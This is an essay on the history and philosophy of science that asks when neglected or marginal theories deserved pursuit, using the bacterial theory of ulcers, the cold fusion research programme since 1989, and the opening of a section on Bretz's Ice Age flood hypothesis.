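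The search covered only work in English, and Radomski and colleagues could not get hold of 21 of the papers. Software had indexed 80 of the original 186 results without human checking, so the search may have missed some relevant work. It also started in 1943, so it cannot show whether the theory had once been popular and declined or had always been marginal. Even with these limits, the usual story that Palmer turned an active field away from bacteria still seems unlikely. If the field had been active, English-language journals, including the leading American ones, should contain more than one serious discussion in eleven years.

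### Why doctors had already lost interest

Early bacteriologists blamed ulcers on the wrong microbes. In 1907 and 1908 a researcher named Turck linked ulcers to a common gut bacterium, but others could not reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then argued that streptococci caused ulcers by spreading through the blood from infected teeth, tonsils or sinuses, and he advised surgeons to remove the infected parts. Others could not reproduce his results either, and patients could live in perfect health with such infections. By 1940 critics had rejected his theory outright.

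Meanwhile, research on acid produced treatments. The American surgeon Lester Dragstedt showed that high acidity alone could cause ulcers, and in 1943 he and a colleague introduced vagotomy, which cuts the nerve that controls acid secretion. Vagotomy remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Other doctors blamed stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War, and some looked for an "ulcer personality". By around 1950 many thought that several causes worked together. A 1950 theory expressed the risk of an ulcer as the ratio of personality, emotional strain and inherited weakness to the body's resistance, and did not include bacteria. So most doctors had stopped thinking about bacteria, and were not choosing between two theories as the usual story has it.

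Whether the bacterial theory was vindicated depends on what we take its core claim to be. Warren and Marshall established that a bacterium causes ulcers, but Rosenow's specific claim, that streptococci from bad teeth cause them, was false, and his critics were right to drop it.

### No band of holdouts

Nobody seems to have maintained the bacterial theory from the 1930s to the 1980s. Several people saw the bacteria in that time without concluding that they caused ulcers. Susumu Ito of Harvard published an excellent photograph of one of the bacteria in 1967. In 1975 two British doctors, Steer and Colin-Jones, found bacteria in 80 per cent of patients with gastric ulcers, but identified them as a different species that may have been a contaminant. Marshall and Warren write that researchers had "repeatedly observed, reported, and then forgotten" these bacteria for at least 45 years.

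John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, was the closest thing to a holdout. He began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, by all reports very successfully. He could not get his results published or persuade the Greek authorities to accept the treatment, and they eventually fined him for continuing. He was right, but Warren's discovery owed nothing to him.

Singer and Garzino Demo repeat the usual story in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), where they argue that varied groups of AI systems will make more discoveries than any single system. They use the ulcer case as an example of how variety protects a field, writing that after Palmer "small pockets of dissent kept the alternative alive". Lykoudis might count as one such pocket, but the decisive evidence did not come from him or from anyone else who had defended the theory through those years.

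Zollman's lesson has the same problem. Radomski and colleagues point out that Palmer can't have misled a field that had already lost interest. They also doubt that the events Zollman describes are plausible in general. If everyone reads a flawed study, more people will believe it, but more people will also be able to notice the flaw, so the likely result is controversy rather than widespread acceptance. Zollman's model may still describe something that can happen in science, but the ulcer case is not an example.

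### Whether the theory deserved pursuit anyway

Šešelja and Straßer argue that the bacterial theory was worth working on in the 1950s, even though there was too little evidence to accept it. They use Lakatos's idea of a protective belt and ask whether a supporter could have answered the objections without giving up the core claim, and whether any promising work was left to do.

A supporter of the bacterial theory could have replied that Palmer failed to find bacteria because he used the wrong stain, and that although acid kills many bacteria, some species resist it better than others. The success of acid-reducing treatments did not settle the question either, since lowering the acid could help an ulcer heal whatever had caused it.

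Doctors had antibiotics by the 1950s and could have tried them on ulcer patients. In the late 1950s Charles Lieber and a colleague in Belgium found that an antibiotic sharply reduced the ammonia in patients' gastric juice, which suggested that bacteria in the stomach were producing it.

The argument is stronger for quick tests than for a whole research programme. Surgeons were already removing pieces of ulcerated stomachs, and a pathologist could have stained some of them with silver in an afternoon or two. Even a small chance that bacteria caused ulcers would have justified that. A bacteriologist starting a programme in 1955 would have wanted to grow the microbe in a dish, and might have spent years failing, because the methods that eventually worked, which use air with little oxygen, became widely known only in the 1970s.

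Šešelja and Straßer conclude, contrary to Zollman, that information spread too poorly in this case. That may be true of Palmer's readers, who could have learned about the silver stain from the 1940 paper. But Palmer himself had cited that paper, so poor communication does not explain his choice. The later text search makes the neglect harder to explain, because it removes Palmer's study as the main reason. Radomski and colleagues leave open why nobody took up a theory worth pursuing.

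### How Warren and Marshall found the bacterium

In 1979 Warren noticed spiral bacteria in samples of inflamed stomach lining. Such samples were available because doctors by then routinely used the fibre-optic endoscope, a flexible tube for looking inside the stomach and removing small pieces of tissue. Thagard (1997), in *Ulcers and Bacteria II*, recounts that Warren switched to a more powerful microscope and then asked for a silver stain, which he had previously used to look for syphilis. The bacteria showed up in large numbers. Over the next three years he collected 135 samples and found that the bacteria were associated with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining.

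Warren was a pathologist and could not study the patients himself. In 1981 the hospital's head of gastroenterology suggested that Marshall, then a trainee, study them. Marshall checked the records of 25 patients with many bacteria and found nothing distinctive about their illnesses. He also gave an antibiotic to a patient with unexplained stomach pain, and both the pain and the gastritis went away, though a single recovery proves little. After a pilot study of 20 patients, he and Warren began a study of 100 in April 1982.

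All 100 patients were having an endoscopy for medical reasons. The doctor doing it took two extra samples from an undamaged part of the stomach lining. One went to Warren, who graded the inflammation and looked for bacteria, and the other went to the microbiology laboratory. Different departments recorded the results separately, and nobody saw a patient's complete results until the statistician had received all the data. A second pathologist graded the last 40 samples without knowing Warren's grades, and in 36 cases agreed with him about whether there was gastritis.

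At first the laboratory threw away its culture plates after two days, and it failed to grow the bacteria from any of the first 34 samples. Over the Easter holiday a plate stayed in the incubator for six days, and the staff found colonies on it when they returned. The laboratory then kept its plates for four days, and in the end grew the bacteria from 11 patients.

The main result was a link between the bacteria and gastritis. Of 57 samples with bacteria, 55 showed gastritis. The bacteria were present in 38 of the 40 samples with active inflammation, but in only 2 of the 31 with no inflammation. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria.

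The link between bacteria and gastritis remained when Marshall and Warren left out the 31 patients with ulcers, which counted against the idea that the bacteria simply settle in existing ulcers. They also found no sign in the questionnaires that antacids let the bacteria in by weakening the stomach's acid. According to the paper, the bacteria can survive in the stomach because they live underneath the mucus that covers the stomach wall, where there is little acid. Some earlier researchers had probably failed to find them because they had cultured only the gastric juice.

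The study still could not show that the bacteria caused anything, since they might prefer a stomach that is already inflamed. Marshall and Warren acknowledge this but believe the bacteria cause gastritis and probably ulcers too.

### From association to cause

The traditional way to show that a microbe causes a disease is to isolate it from a patient, give it to a healthy animal and see whether the animal falls ill. Marshall tried this and failed, so in July 1984 he tried it on himself. According to the Lasker Foundation, which awards medical prizes, a technician scraped the bacteria from two culture dishes into beef broth, and Marshall drank it.

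An endoscopy beforehand had found no bacteria in his stomach. About a week later he was vomiting and had headaches and foul breath. After ten days a second endoscopy showed that the bacteria had colonized his stomach. On the fourteenth day he began taking an antibiotic, and his symptoms disappeared within 24 hours.

Marshall's experiment on himself, the most famous part of the story, was good evidence that the bacteria can cause gastritis in a healthy person. It proved less than people often suppose, because he did not develop an ulcer, and a single subject who knows what he has swallowed is weak evidence about symptoms.

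The evidence about the cause of ulcers came from trials that tried to remove the bacteria. Drugs that reduce acid already healed over 90 per cent of ulcers, compared with about 30 per cent for a placebo, according to Science-Based Medicine, a website on medical evidence. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. If bacteria were the underlying cause, ulcers should not return after the bacteria were gone.

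Between 1985 and 1987 Marshall, Warren and seven colleagues treated 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the bacteria. They gave each patient, at random, either an acid-reducing drug or a bismuth compound, a metal salt that kills the bacteria, along with either an antibiotic or a placebo. Neither the patients nor the doctors treating them knew the laboratory results.

Bismuth with the antibiotic cleared the infection most often, in 20 of 27 patients. After ten weeks the ulcer had healed in 92 per cent of the patients without detectable bacteria and in 61 per cent of those who still had them. Over the following year ulcers returned in 21 per cent of the patients whose infection had cleared and in 84 per cent of the others.

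These percentages compare patients who lost the bacteria with patients who kept them, rather than the trial's randomized groups. Nearly all the patients who lost the bacteria had taken bismuth, which might have protected the stomach in some other way, so the trial alone left some doubt. Other researchers removed that doubt over the next few years by curing ulcers with different combinations of drugs.

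In February 1994 the United States National Institutes of Health held a conference to settle the question. A panel of 14 people, none of whom had publicly taken a side, heard 22 speakers, including some sceptics. The panel concluded that ulcer patients with the infection need drugs that kill the bacteria. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel Prize in 2005 for discovering "the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* and its role in gastritis and peptic ulcer disease".

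### How quickly the field took notice

Popular accounts describe years of ridicule. In *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer* (2010), Weintraub writes that the medical elite were wrong about ulcers "and didn't want to hear otherwise". These accounts are partly true. In 1983 the Australian Gastroenterological Society rejected Marshall's proposal for a talk. Referees for the British medical journal *The Lancet* were negative about the 1984 paper, and the editors hesitated before publishing it. Walter Peterson, a sceptical gastroenterologist, told Good Morning America that Marshall "came across as a zealot" and called his opponents the "Acid Mafia".

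But the resistance came mostly from gastroenterologists. Microbiologists had no theory of ulcers to defend. When Marshall presented the results to them at a workshop in Brussels in 1983, researchers from several countries were interested, and some went home and looked for the bacteria in their own patients. By September 1983 a group in England had grown them too. Thagard calls this an "epistemic end run", after the American football tactic of going around the defence. As more microbiologists confirmed the finding, gastroenterologists began to take it more seriously. A few researchers who tried to refute Marshall's claims ended up confirming them.

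Citations also suggest that the field noticed the 1984 paper early. In *Predictive Effects of Novelty Measured by Temporal Embeddings* (2018), He and Chen report that about 10 per cent of the research articles on peptic ulcer published in 1986 cited it. That is a large share for a two-year-old paper. In *Towards an Explanatory and Computational Theory of Scientific Discovery* (2009), Chen, Chen and colleagues find that citations of the 1984 paper rose sharply between 1986 and 1988. With 711 citations, it was the most cited work in ulcer research from 1980 to 2007. By 1989 well over a hundred papers on the bacterium's role in gastritis and ulcers had appeared.

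Some of the early citations of Marshall and Warren's paper may have come from people who disputed it. Chen and colleagues see signs of slow acceptance, because 371 other works had a sharper rise in citations. That is weak evidence of resistance, since a paper cited steadily for twenty years will have a less pronounced peak than one that is briefly popular. Still, the citations show that specialists did not ignore Marshall and Warren for long.

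Many of the doubters also had good reasons in the mid-1980s. The evidence was an association, a self-experiment that produced no ulcer and a few small studies. Most people who carry the bacteria never get an ulcer, which made it harder to believe that the bacteria caused ulcers. According to Thagard, even gastroenterologists who were very interested in the idea were annoyed to hear it pushed so hard at conferences before anyone had done careful experiments. When researchers did those experiments, opinion changed within a few years.

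The panel reached its verdict ten years after the 1984 paper, whereas continental drift took far longer to be accepted. Warren and Marshall persisted against the majority during that decade, but new evidence kept arriving. Ordinary doctors took longer to change than researchers did. In 1996 many still treated ulcers with antacids alone, and some patients who had read about the bacterium in the newspapers had to tell their doctors.

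## Cold fusion since 1989

On 23 March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion in a small electrical cell near room temperature. Most laboratories that tried could not reproduce the result, and within months most physicists had dismissed it. Some researchers carried on, and a few still work on it 37 years later. Continental drift was also deeply unpopular 37 years after Wegener's lecture, so the elapsed time alone doesn't show whether cold fusion is a wasted programme.

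### What Fleischmann and Pons reported

Their cell held palladium and platinum electrodes in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose nucleus has a neutron as well as a proton. An electric current splits the water, and the deuterium soaks into the palladium, which readily absorbs hydrogen. Fleischmann was one of the leading electrochemists of his day and had worked with palladium and deuterium for about 40 years.

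He and Pons used calorimetry to compare the heat that came out of their cells with the electrical energy that went in. Some cells seemed to give out more than they received. According to National Geographic's *Cold fusion remains elusive*, the two men reported hundreds of times more heat than chemistry could account for. They concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

Pons and Fleischmann hurried their announcement because they feared that Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University, would publish first. Jones, however, claimed only a few neutrons above the natural background and no extra heat. Their April paper described the apparatus only in part, and it omitted or was vague about how they had prepared the palladium, how they had calibrated the cells and what control experiments they had run.

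### Why there should have been neutrons

Nuclei repel each other because they are all positively charged. Two deuterium nuclei can still fuse by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. For bare nuclei the chance of tunnelling is roughly

P ≈ exp(−31.4 / √E)

where *E* is the energy of the collision in thousands of electronvolts (keV). At room temperature *E* is about 0.000025, and P is a decimal point followed by more than 2,700 zeros. The electrons in a metal cancel part of the repulsion and improve the odds enormously, but on ordinary theory nowhere near enough to warm a jar of water.

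Even if palladium somehow overcomes this obstacle, deuterium fusion has well-known products. About half the time it makes a light form of helium and a fast neutron, and the rest of the time it makes tritium (the heaviest form of hydrogen) and a fast proton. Each fusion releases an average of about 3.65 million electronvolts, or 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. A cell producing one watt of heat would need about 1.7 trillion fusions a second and would emit about 850 billion neutrons a second. Anyone standing a metre from it without shielding would receive a fatal dose within an hour.

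Nobody measured anything close to this. In rare cases deuterium fusion makes ordinary helium and a powerful gamma ray instead, but the gamma rays were missing too. Fleischmann and Pons published a gamma-ray spectrum as evidence, but critics at MIT showed that it was wrong. Supporters of the claim therefore needed a second unknown process, which would turn nearly all the energy into heat and emit almost no radiation.

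### The replications

The fullest defence of the field is Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026), in *Gatekeeping*. Jonah Messinger and Florian Metzler do cold fusion research at MIT, and Huw Price is a philosopher who has written in favour of the field for a decade. They call their history "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased.

They argue that most of the experiments of 1989 were not replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had not released their recipe and other laboratories had to guess it. The number of electrodes tested was also a problem. Peter Hagelstein, an MIT physicist who had early access to Fleischmann, says that Fleischmann and Pons found excess heat in only 10 to 20 per cent of their palladium electrodes, while the well-known failed experiment at MIT used a single electrode. If Fleischmann and Pons were right, a test of one electrode would have found nothing at least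 80 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the effect at least once, a laboratory would have had to test between 14 and 29 electrodes.

So no single failure refuted the claim, but many laboratories failed to reproduce the effect, and together their results count against it unless they all made the same mistake. Occasional measuring errors could also produce an effect that appears in one cell in seven and that nobody can reproduce at will. At a meeting of the American Physical Society in Baltimore on 1 May 1989, the Caltech chemist Nathan Lewis suggested how such errors could arise. Poor mixing could leave hot spots that distort the temperature readings, the palladium could store energy and release it later, and Fleischmann and Pons had run too few controls.

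Michael McKubre, an electrochemist at the research institute SRI International in California, wrote in 2008 that he knew of only one attempt to copy the original experiment exactly, by a French team led by Lonchampt. In 1996 the team reported excess heat of 0 to 5 per cent below 70 °C, about 10 per cent up to 99 °C, and as much as 150 per cent at boiling. Excess heat is hardest to measure at boiling, because the result depends on how much water left the cell as steam and how much as droplets, and steam carries away far more energy.

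### Two official reviews

The US Department of Energy appointed a panel on cold fusion in April 1989. In its final report that November, the panel stated that the experiments gave no convincing evidence of a useful energy source, and that fusion at room temperature would require "an entirely new nuclear process". It advised against special funding or research centres but was sympathetic to modest support for well-designed experiments through ordinary funding channels.

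The panel's two chairmen disagreed about the report's tone. Norman Ramsey, who had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics, said he would resign unless the panel added a preamble he had written. The panel accepted it, and the other chairman, John Huizenga, later wrote that it had weakened the report somewhat. In the preamble Ramsey conceded that even one short but valid period of cold fusion would be revolutionary. He also explained why the dispute was hard to end. Supporters agreed that the experiments did not work reliably, so they could blame any failed experiment, however careful, on unknown conditions, and they could answer any theoretical objection by saying that nobody had found the right theory yet.

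The US Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion again in 2004, after Hagelstein, McKubre and others asked it to. They wrote a survey of the evidence, which eighteen reviewers from several disciplines assessed. Nine of the reviewers also spent a day at McKubre's laboratory. A third of the eighteen were at least somewhat convinced that there was evidence of nuclear reactions at low energies, and two thirds were not. Nearly all agreed that agencies should consider individual proposals on their merits. McKubre reported that almost all of the nine visitors were positive, but he was their host and his is the only account of their reaction.

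Messinger and colleagues are right that neither review calls the field pseudoscience. But the panels were responding to a request for funding, and after fifteen years of work most of the reviewers still found the evidence unconvincing.

### How the work continued

Researchers attributed the failures to the palladium. At a conference in Hawaii in December 1993, American and Japanese groups reported that they never saw excess heat when the metal held fewer than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, and essentially always saw it above that level.

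This was a good scientific move because it turned an excuse into a prediction that others could test. If it had held up, any competent laboratory could have loaded its palladium past 0.85 and observed the heat. No such experiment emerged. Ludwik Kowalski, a nuclear physicist who joined the field in 2002, recalls in *Hot topics in cold fusion* (Kowalski, 2010) that he was looking for one demonstration that worked on demand. In 2021 ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for risky energy research, still found no widely accepted experiment of that kind. By 2026 defenders were adding the metal's fine structure, the electrode's treatment and the cell's history to the list of conditions that a failed experiment might have missed.

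Researchers now mostly call the field low-energy nuclear reactions (LENR) and, since 2002, also condensed matter nuclear science. These names avoid the ridicule attached to "cold fusion" and are broader. It is much easier to maintain that some nuclear reaction happens in some metal than that palladium in heavy water produces usable heat by fusion.

Mainstream journals rarely accepted their papers, so the researchers held their own conferences and founded the *Journal of Condensed Matter Nuclear Science*. The Caltech physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides, wrote that the 1994 meeting in Hawaii looked like any scientific conference but had little criticism from within. The participants felt under siege and accepted one another's results for fear of helping their enemies, which also let cranks flourish. McKubre later blamed secrecy as well, writing in 2017 that many researchers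 had hidden their best methods in the hope of fame or fortune, and that he was as guilty as anyone.

Cold fusion research kept receiving money from people who could afford a long shot. David Nagel, a former division head at the US Naval Research Laboratory, told Ventura (2026) in *Cold Fusion & LENR*, an interview for a website devoted to unorthodox physics, that three Navy laboratories took up the subject. He said the Navy's involvement began when he was summoned the day after the press conference. In 2012 the University of Missouri opened a cold fusion institute with 5.5 million dollars from donors. That year the Japanese businessman Hideki Yoshino founded a company, Clean Planet. The Mitsubishi Corporation and the boiler maker Miura have since invested in it, and Tokyo's government awarded it a billion yen in 2025. From 2020 the European Union funded two projects worth almost 10 million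 euros together.

An investor's interest is weak evidence that an effect exists, because even someone who doubts it may risk a small sum for a slim chance at a new source of energy. Such funding can keep a programme going for decades without any experiment that persuades outsiders.

### Three careers

Hagelstein has worked on cold fusion since 1989, largely on theories of how a metal might absorb fusion energy without radiation. He told Discover that about 20 basic experiments were of interest. In 2025 he was still explaining why the 1989 replications had come too early.

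McKubre had worked with Fleischmann in Southampton in the 1970s and had good reason to trust him. In January 1992 a cell exploded in McKubre's laboratory and killed a colleague, Andrew Riley. McKubre, who died in 2025, continued the experiments and became the field's most respected experimenter. He was also one of its sharper critics, complaining that researchers hardly ever copied one another's experiments exactly and so could not tell a real effect from an error.

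Jean-Paul Biberian, a French physicist who previously studied surfaces, has worked on cold fusion for three decades. He told Ventura in November 2026 that he works in a 36-square-metre laboratory at his home near Avignon. He has largely moved from palladium in heavy water to heating a nickel-alloy powder to around 1,000 °C. He reports 10 watts of excess heat from 10 grams of powder and plans an experiment that should give 100 watts, and later a reactor of several kilowatts. A further interview, *Jean-Paul Biberian* (Ventura, 2026), describes him as still experimenting long after retirement, now also on a device that he believes turns the same effect directly into electricity.

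Biberian is the only source for the 10 watts, and heat is hard to measure at such temperatures. The heat a hot object radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. In a reactor that radiates 250 watts, for example, a temperature reading that is wrong by 1 per cent, or about 13 degrees, shifts the calculated heat by 10 watts. A larger experiment would be a fair test, since a real effect should grow with the amount of powder.

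None of the three was a crank when he began, and they all had the skills the work required. They spent most of their working lives on it, and each reported positive results or defended other people's, but they could not give an outsider a procedure that worked.

### The reputation trap

In 2015 Price argued that the field was caught in a "reputation trap" (reprinted in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price 2022). Scientists who take cold fusion seriously lose standing, so hardly anyone looks at the evidence, and nobody listens when those who have already lost standing offer new evidence. A mistaken rejection could therefore last indefinitely.

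Price says that the failures of 1989 could justify only a provisional rejection, and that the physicists he has asked call cold fusion very unlikely but not impossible. He adds that if cold fusion is false, a few more experiments waste a little money, but if it is real, ignoring it means losing a clean source of energy. On this view, the 1989 panel should have looked for convincing evidence that the effect did not exist, rather than convincing evidence that it did.

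There is plenty of evidence for the trap. Julian Schwinger, a Nobel laureate in physics, submitted a paper in August 1989 that proposed a mechanism for cold fusion and suggested experiments to test it. He found the reviewers so contemptuous that he resigned from the American Physical Society. In 1990 an editor at *Nature* wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner. In 2009 the physicist Rob Duncan said on American television that he had found one laboratory's excess heat to be real. A prominent professor then phoned him in anger and refused to go through the data. More recently, a researcher complained in the Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* that a *Wired* journalist had compared the field to an "aggrieved mini-cult".

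The usual reply is that physicists had good scientific grounds for doubting cold fusion. Why Evolution Is True's *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a blog post about Price's essay, says that the failure to detect gamma rays was enough on its own to put cold fusion in strong doubt. Price can correctly answer that missing radiation excludes only ordinary fusion. But if the products of the process and the condition the metal must be in are both unknown, the hypothesis predicts very little except that some experiments will measure excess heat.

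The argument from the size of the prize would apply equally to perpetual motion machines. Their inventors all offer limitless energy, yet nobody thinks the energy department must show that each machine fails. The size of the prize matters only in combination with how likely the claim is to be true, and in 1989 the missing neutrons were a strong reason to think that likelihood very low. Nor can anyone produce the proof that Price and his colleagues wanted from the panel, because, as Ramsey had seen, supporters could always attribute a failure to the wrong conditions. The chemists Jay Labinger and Stephen Weininger took up this difficulty in *Controversy in Chemistry*, using cold fusion as one of their cases to ask how one proves a negative.

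Price's example turned out badly. His 2015 essay relied on Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working cold fusion reactor, the E-Cat. Price had bet a dinner on him. Two teams of Swedish and Italian physicists had reported large amounts of excess heat from the device, and an American investor had bought a licence. Price admitted that fraud or measurement error was still conceivable. Rossi and the investor's company soon ended up in court, where they settled in 2017. No E-Cat has become a working power source, so people outside the trap lost nothing by ignoring Rossi.

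Price is right that mockery discouraged honest checks, and that this did harm even if cold fusion is false. Experiments can address whether it also hid a real effect. If the reputation trap was the main obstacle, respected, well-funded scientists who enter the field with an open mind should find evidence of the effect. Several such groups have entered the field since 2015.

### Google's search

In 2015 Google began funding a re-examination of cold fusion that eventually cost about 10 million dollars. Around 30 researchers worked on some 12 projects, and the programme stayed confidential until they published their results in *Nature* in 2019. They tried to pack palladium with very high amounts of deuterium, built calorimeters that work at high temperature and pressure, and looked for nuclear reactions at low energies. They found no evidence of cold fusion, but wrote that they could not exclude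 it entirely because the conditions its supporters call for are very hard to produce.

Messinger and colleagues object that the Google teams repeated the error of 1989 by trying to replicate experiments that nobody had ever specified well enough for anyone to copy. That weakens Google's result as a refutation, but it also counts against the field, whose members had had 26 years by 2015 to write down a procedure others could follow. Google's teams were sympathetic, patient and well equipped, and their reputations survived, so the reputation trap does not explain why they found no evidence of cold fusion.

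The work had useful by-products. The researchers learned more about metals that contain a lot of hydrogen. A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also used an electrical discharge to drive deuterium into metal, and measured about 100 times more fusion than the theory for bare nuclei predicts. That finding led to the experiments described below.

### ARPA-E's eight projects

In 2023 ARPA-E announced about 10 million dollars for eight projects, which ARPA-E's *Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* lists.

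| Team | Purpose | Grant (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Look for neutrons from metals loaded with hydrogen gas and stimulated by lasers | 2,000,000 |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | Count nuclear reactions in metals at energies below 500 electronvolts | 1,500,000 |
| Stanford University | Look for nuclear products from metal nanoparticles in deuterium gas | 1,500,000 |
| Energetics Technology Center | Place a particle detector very close to a palladium electrode | 1,500,000 |
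| Texas Tech University | Analyse materials and detect nuclear products, also for the other teams | 1,150,000 |
| University of Michigan | Test claims of excess heat from palladium–nickel nanocomposites | 1,108,412 |
| University of Michigan | Measure neutrons, gamma rays and ions for the other teams | 902,213 |
| Amphionic | Vary the size, shape and spacing of palladium particles in electrodes | 295,924 |

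The agency wanted either an experiment that any laboratory could repeat or grounds for ruling the phenomenon out. It therefore gave priority to detecting radiation, which is direct evidence of a nuclear reaction, and only one of the eight grants is mainly about excess heat. This was the right choice, because researchers had argued about calorimeters for over thirty years, and neutron counts at the right energy leave much less room for dispute.

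The programme's most striking publication so far came from the Berkeley project. Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues released *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* in December 2025, and *Nature Communications* published it in July 2026.

The researchers clamped a palladium or titanium foil, a quarter of a millimetre thick, between an electrochemical cell and a vacuum chamber. The cell drove deuterium into one side of the foil, much as in Fleischmann and Pons's experiment. They fired a beam of deuterium ions at the other side, at collision energies between 0.25 and 6.5 keV, and counted the neutrons and protons that came out.

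Above 2.5 keV, fusion fell as the beam energy dropped, but more slowly than it would for bare nuclei. The usual explanation is screening, in which electrons in the metal partly shield the nuclei from each other's charge. Researchers express its strength as an energy added to that of the collision. For palladium it was 0.8 keV with the beam alone and 1.7 keV when the cell was also loading deuterium. For titanium it rose from 0.3 to 0.9 keV.

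Below 2.5 keV the fusion rate levelled off, although it was expected to keep falling steeply. At 0.25 keV it was more than 10¹⁸ times the rate expected for bare nuclei.

By the formula above, the tunnelling chance for bare nuclei at 0.25 keV is about 5 × 10⁻²⁸. Even multiplied by the factor of 10¹⁸, it is less than one in a billion. Karahadian and colleagues say that their rates are many orders of magnitude too low for producing energy.

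Nobody yet knows why the rate levels off. The extra fusion may happen at defects in the metal, where deuterium collects and the screening is stronger, or an unknown nuclear resonance may help. *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026) tests another idea, that each incoming ion briefly heats the metal along its track and deuterium fuses in the heat. The Berkeley and Davis researchers hope for compact neutron sources. Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion materials matter* (2026) lists medical therapy and imaging among the possible uses.

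### The Thunderbird Reactor

Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia who had led the Google group's publication, continued the research with other funders. In August 2025 his team reported in *Nature* on a bench-top device, the Thunderbird Reactor, that shoots deuterium ions into a palladium target. The ions alone caused some fusion, and the rate rose and then levelled off as deuterium built up in the metal. When the researchers then switched on an electrochemical cell behind the target to push in more deuterium, the rate rose by a further 15 per cent on average.

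The University of British Columbia researchers counted neutrons and did not measure heat. The university's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) reports that one volt in the cell had the same effect as 800 atmospheres of pressure. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) reports that the device produces less than a ten-billionth of the energy it consumes. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, Philip Ball, a science writer and former editor at *Nature*, puts the shortfall at a factor of more than ten trillion.

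Ball says that Berlinguette's team has been vindicated in its hunch that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying. He also says that the result does not show that the Utah claim had any merit.

### Why the new results do not support the 1989 claim

In both new experiments, a beam supplies the energy that brings the nuclei together. Even the weakest beam in the foil experiment produced collisions with about ten thousand times the typical energy of particles at room temperature. Fleischmann and Pons used no beam and said they didn't need one. Karahadian and colleagues came close to testing this claim directly. When they switched off the beam and went on loading deuterium electrochemically, the proton signal dropped to background.

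The fusion products also count against the 1989 claim. Both metals emitted the neutrons and protons that physicists expect from deuterium fusion, and loading the metal raised the two by similar amounts. So the fusion that researchers can demonstrate in palladium gives off the usual radiation. Anyone who believes in the heat reported in 1989 has to suppose that a different process in the same metal makes far more energy without that radiation.

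The results show that a metal can change fusion rates far more than simple theory predicts. Messinger, Metzler and Price count this in the field's favour and say that early reports suggest ARPA-E's programme succeeded. The programme did find a repeatable nuclear signal. But physicists have known since the 1930s that deuterium ions fuse when they strike deuterium in a solid, and researchers were using beams to measure screening in metals long before Google funded any work. Nobody rejected cold fusion in 1989 because they doubted either of these things.

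Some of the continuing interest in "cold fusion" is in a different process. In Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026), George Musser recounts how Price drew him back to the subject, where he found a thriving research programme on exotic atoms. In these atoms a muon, a heavy relative of the electron, pulls nuclei close enough together to fuse at low temperatures. Physicists already called this process cold fusion in 1956, and it is unrelated to the work of Fleischmann and Pons.

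### Whether the programme was without result

The core claim of 1989 was that deuterium in palladium fuses at around room temperature and gives usable heat. It is fair to call work on that claim "without result". After 37 years, nobody has established the claim with evidence that its opponents accept, no experiment works on demand, and nobody sells a device, although several companies have been trying to for more than a decade.

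The 1989 claim did lead to some useful work. Without the Utah announcement, Google would probably not have funded its programme, and the Thunderbird Reactor and perhaps the foil experiment would not exist. These are useful instruments, and the levelling-off below 2.5 keV is a puzzle for nuclear physicists. But the useful results came late, from groups that set aside the main method of the previous 25 years, using beams to cause the reactions and measuring particles instead of heat. Crediting these results to Fleischmann and Pons would mean replacing their original claim with a weaker one, that metals affect fusion rates, after seeing which part survived.

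Hagelstein, Biberian and others have not given up and consider the matter unresolved. On the record up to the end of 2026, "wasted" is the better label for outsiders to apply to the search for excess heat. A repeatable experiment with no beam could still overturn that verdict, and such a result would be much harder to ignore than in 1989 because ARPA-E has now equipped laboratories to look for the neutrons.

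## Four further cases: floods, neural networks, Cyc and gravitational waves

People usually cite continental drift, ulcers and cold fusion, but a comparison needs more than three cases. Geologists eventually accepted J Harlen Bretz's theory that giant floods carved part of Washington State, and AI researchers came to accept neural networks. Douglas Lenat's effort to write down common sense for a computer did not succeed, and Joseph Weber did not convince other physicists that he had detected gravitational waves.

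### Bretz and the Ice Age floods

In eastern Washington, long strips of bare black basalt, known locally as scabland, cut through hills of fertile wind-blown silt. The strips contain dry canyons, mounds of gravel and cliffs shaped like waterfalls. Around 1909 Bretz, then a high-school science teacher in Seattle, noticed one of the dry waterfalls on a new government map and wondered how it had formed with no river leading to it. Geologists at the University of Washington could not tell him. He took a doctorate in glacial geology at Chicago, joined the faculty there, and in 1922 began taking students to the scablands every summer.

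In 1923 Bretz proposed that a huge, brief flood from the edge of the ice sheet had stripped away the silt and cut the canyons. According to GSA Today (2022), he based this mainly on channels that cross the ridges between valleys. A river normally stays in its valley, so water can cut such channels only if it has filled the valleys to the top.

Bretz published his flood hypothesis in the *Journal of Geology* just after he received tenure and joined the journal's editorial board (Baker 2008, *The Spokane Flood debates*). As an editor, he could approve the paper himself, according to Baker (2023, *J Harlen Bretz the cataclysmic Late Pleistocene mega flooding origin*).

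Bretz also named a test that could have refuted him. All the water must have left through the Snake and Columbia valleys, so he would be wrong if they showed no sign of a great flood. He found signs that the water just below where the two rivers meet had stood more than 200 metres above the modern river. A colleague calculated a flow of nearly 2 million cubic metres a second, or about 160 cubic kilometres a day.

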